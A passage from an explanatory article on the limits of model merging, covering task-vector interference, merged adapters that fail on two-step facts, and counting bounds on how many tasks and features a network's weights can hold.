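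How serious that is depends on α. With α = −0.2 and λ = 1, both scores are 0.8. The labels are still correct, and multiplying both vectors by 1.25 would restore both scores to 1, so in this simplified picture the problem comes partly from fixing the first coefficient. At α = −1, the two tasks require opposite labels for the same tokens, a selection conflict that no weights can resolve.

The simplified picture also limits the number of tasks when their vectors have negative cosines. If n tasks all have the same cosine α with one another and each vector has the coefficient λ, every task scores λ(1 + (n − 1)α). For α = −0.1, this reaches zero at n = 11, where the vectors cancel completely. For perpendicular tasks, the score stays at λ for any n. This agrees with another theorem by Li and colleagues, which covers any number of perpendicular tasks. They designed it for new tasks that combine patterns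 from the merged ones, but if the new task is one of the merged tasks, the theorem's conditions reduce to a coefficient slightly above 1 and a small enough β. The number of tasks is then limited to d, the dimension of the token space, because at most d perpendicular patterns fit in it. Li and colleagues also prove that a rank-1 approximation of each task vector is enough in this setting, so this limit matches the earlier estimate that T · r can be at most d.

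To test the theory, they trained a small vision transformer to tell odd digits from even ones in coloured images. In one task, odd digits were usually red. In the other, they were also usually red (aligned), usually green (contradictory), or equally often either colour (irrelevant). The table gives accuracy at the best λ for keeping both tasks and at the best λ for removing task 2:

| Tasks | λ to keep both | Task 1 | Task 2 | λ to remove task 2 | Task 1 | Task 2 |
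|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The contradictory merge scored 17 points lower than the fine-tuned models on one task and 34 points lower on the other. The fine-tuned models had learned to rely on colour, and their colour rules conflicted when their weights were added. Storage isn't the obstacle, because digit shape gives the correct answer in both tasks, so a model that ignored colour could do both.

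The proofs define removal as a high loss on the unwanted task, so a model that nearly always gives the wrong answer counts as having had the task removed. With two possible answers, guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. A model with an accuracy of 5% still responds to the colours but applies the rule backwards. The proofs also start from a base model with random weights, which had not learned task 2. For irrelevant tasks, the removal theorem holds even at λ = 0, with no subtraction. It therefore shows that subtracting τ₂ does little harm to task 1, but not that subtraction can remove something learned in pre-training.

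### Facts that don't chain

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Position* that merging can fail with only two adapters. Suppose one adapter teaches a model that Ana's spouse is Ben, and another teaches it that Ben lives in Cairo. By their theorem, a model with the sum of the two adapters won't correctly answer where Ana's spouse lives.

They too use a one-layer model. Its final layers act as a lookup table, in which the internal signal k for a prompt is the key and the answer is the value. To change one answer, the smallest possible adapter is

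(new answer − old answer) · kᵀ / ‖k‖²

This replaces the old answer with the new one for the prompt k itself, and affects any other prompt in proportion to its overlap with k. The two-step question mentions Ana, the spouse relation and the residence relation, so its signal partly overlaps with both keys. The model adds some of "Ben" and some of "Cairo" to its output, but it never finds Ben first and then looks up where Ben lives.

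Giving the second adapter more weight could make "Cairo" the top answer without identifying Ben as Ana's spouse. If that adapter also stores the fact that Dan lives in Lima, it raises "Cairo" and "Lima" by the same amount, because nothing in the question about Ana's spouse distinguishes Ben from Dan. Chen and colleagues extend the argument to weighted averages and to large libraries of adapters.

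Experiments with models of 3 to 70 billion weights fit the theorem. The experiments used 100 invented chains of two facts. One adapter was trained on the first facts and another on the second facts, and the two adapters were then combined. Accuracy on questions that required both facts stayed below 10%, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. An adapter trained directly on the answers to those questions scored 100%.

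But a single adapter trained on both kinds of one-step fact also failed, scoring at most 10.9%, which was no better than merging. The failure therefore reflects a limit on what models learn from isolated facts and isn't specific to adding weights. It also doesn't depend on the number of adapters, since it appears at the smallest number that could show it.

Chen and colleagues then added worked examples of two-step reasoning about other, fictional people to both adapters' training data. Plain averaging of the adapters still reached only 2 to 15%. With the same adapters, a router called Arrow, which weights each adapter by how well it matches the model's current internal signal, reached 74 to 95%. The adapters therefore contained the information the task required, and averaging lost it, much as in the image experiments with masks.

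### What counting proves

A limit on storage follows from the fact that weights have finite precision. If each of P weights can hold b bits, the model has at most 2^(bP) distinguishable settings. Suppose that a task could take any of K equally likely forms, so that learning it means storing log₂K bits, and that T such tasks are independent. The model needs a different setting for each of the K^T combinations, which requires

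T ≤ bP / log₂K

With 16-bit weights, b can't exceed 16. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6 bits per weight in GPT-style models, so a model with a billion weights could hold about 3.6 billion bits. That is enough for about 5,800 tasks if each takes 620,000 bits, the amount Tan and colleagues found in one small adapter.

By the same arithmetic, the ceiling for ViT-B/32 is far above the number of tasks at which merging has been observed to fail. If its 113 million weights also held 3.6 bits each, they would hold about 407 million bits in total. Memorising the labels of 50,000 images in 100 categories takes 50,000 × log₂100, or about 332,000 bits. Eight such data sets would fill less than 1% of the capacity, and about 1,200 would fill it. Real tasks should usually need fewer bits, because labels follow patterns. Pre-training already uses an unknown share of this capacity, so the true ceiling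 is lower, but joint training on eight tasks shows that there was still room for eight.

A related limit applies to how much a network can compute with the features it stores. Networks often use more features than they have neurons by representing each feature as a direction across many neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. This works because only a few features are active at a time. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks that compute m new features from existing ones, such as a feature that is active only when two particular others are. It proves that describing the weights of such a network takes at least on the order of m log m bits. With a fixed number of bits per weight, a network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

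For networks that never make mistakes, the proof is again by counting. Suppose a network has 1,000 input features, which form 499,500 pairs, and 1,000 outputs that each detect one pair. Specifying a pair takes about 19 bits, so there are roughly 2^18,900 possible lists of outputs, and each list needs different weight values. At 3.6 bits per weight, that takes at least 5,300 weights, or one square layer about 73 neurons wide. Adler and Shavit extend the result to networks that make some errors. It applies to any architecture and any training method, so no merging method can avoid it.

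They also construct networks whose width is within a factor of about √(log m) of the minimum. Merely representing features takes far fewer neurons, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, therefore distinguishes the features that a layer can represent, those that later layers can read out together, and those that the network can compute.

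How much a network can compute also depends on how it handles the small errors that superposition causes. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares two designs for layers with d neurons. One passes approximate values between layers and corrects them along the way, and its proven capacity grows roughly as d^1.5. The other applies a threshold after each stage to remove small errors, and its capacity gets close to d². At d = 1,000, these capacities are about 32,000 and one million, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both designs use weights chosen to control errors, whereas merging adds the weights of experts that were not trained to correct the errors the others introduce.

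These bounds don't predict when merging will fail in practice. They apply to the best weights that could exist, while merging produces one particular setting. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that several mechanisms are compatible with a layer that has far fewer dimensions than features, so counting dimensions can't identify which one a network uses. The merge of maths and code experts that collapsed had about 7 billion weights, enough to store some 25 billion bits at the measured rate, but it failed with two tasks. To predict merging failures from the counting bound, researchers would need to know how many bits each task adds to what the base model already holds, and then show that adding weights can produce a model anywhere near the limit.
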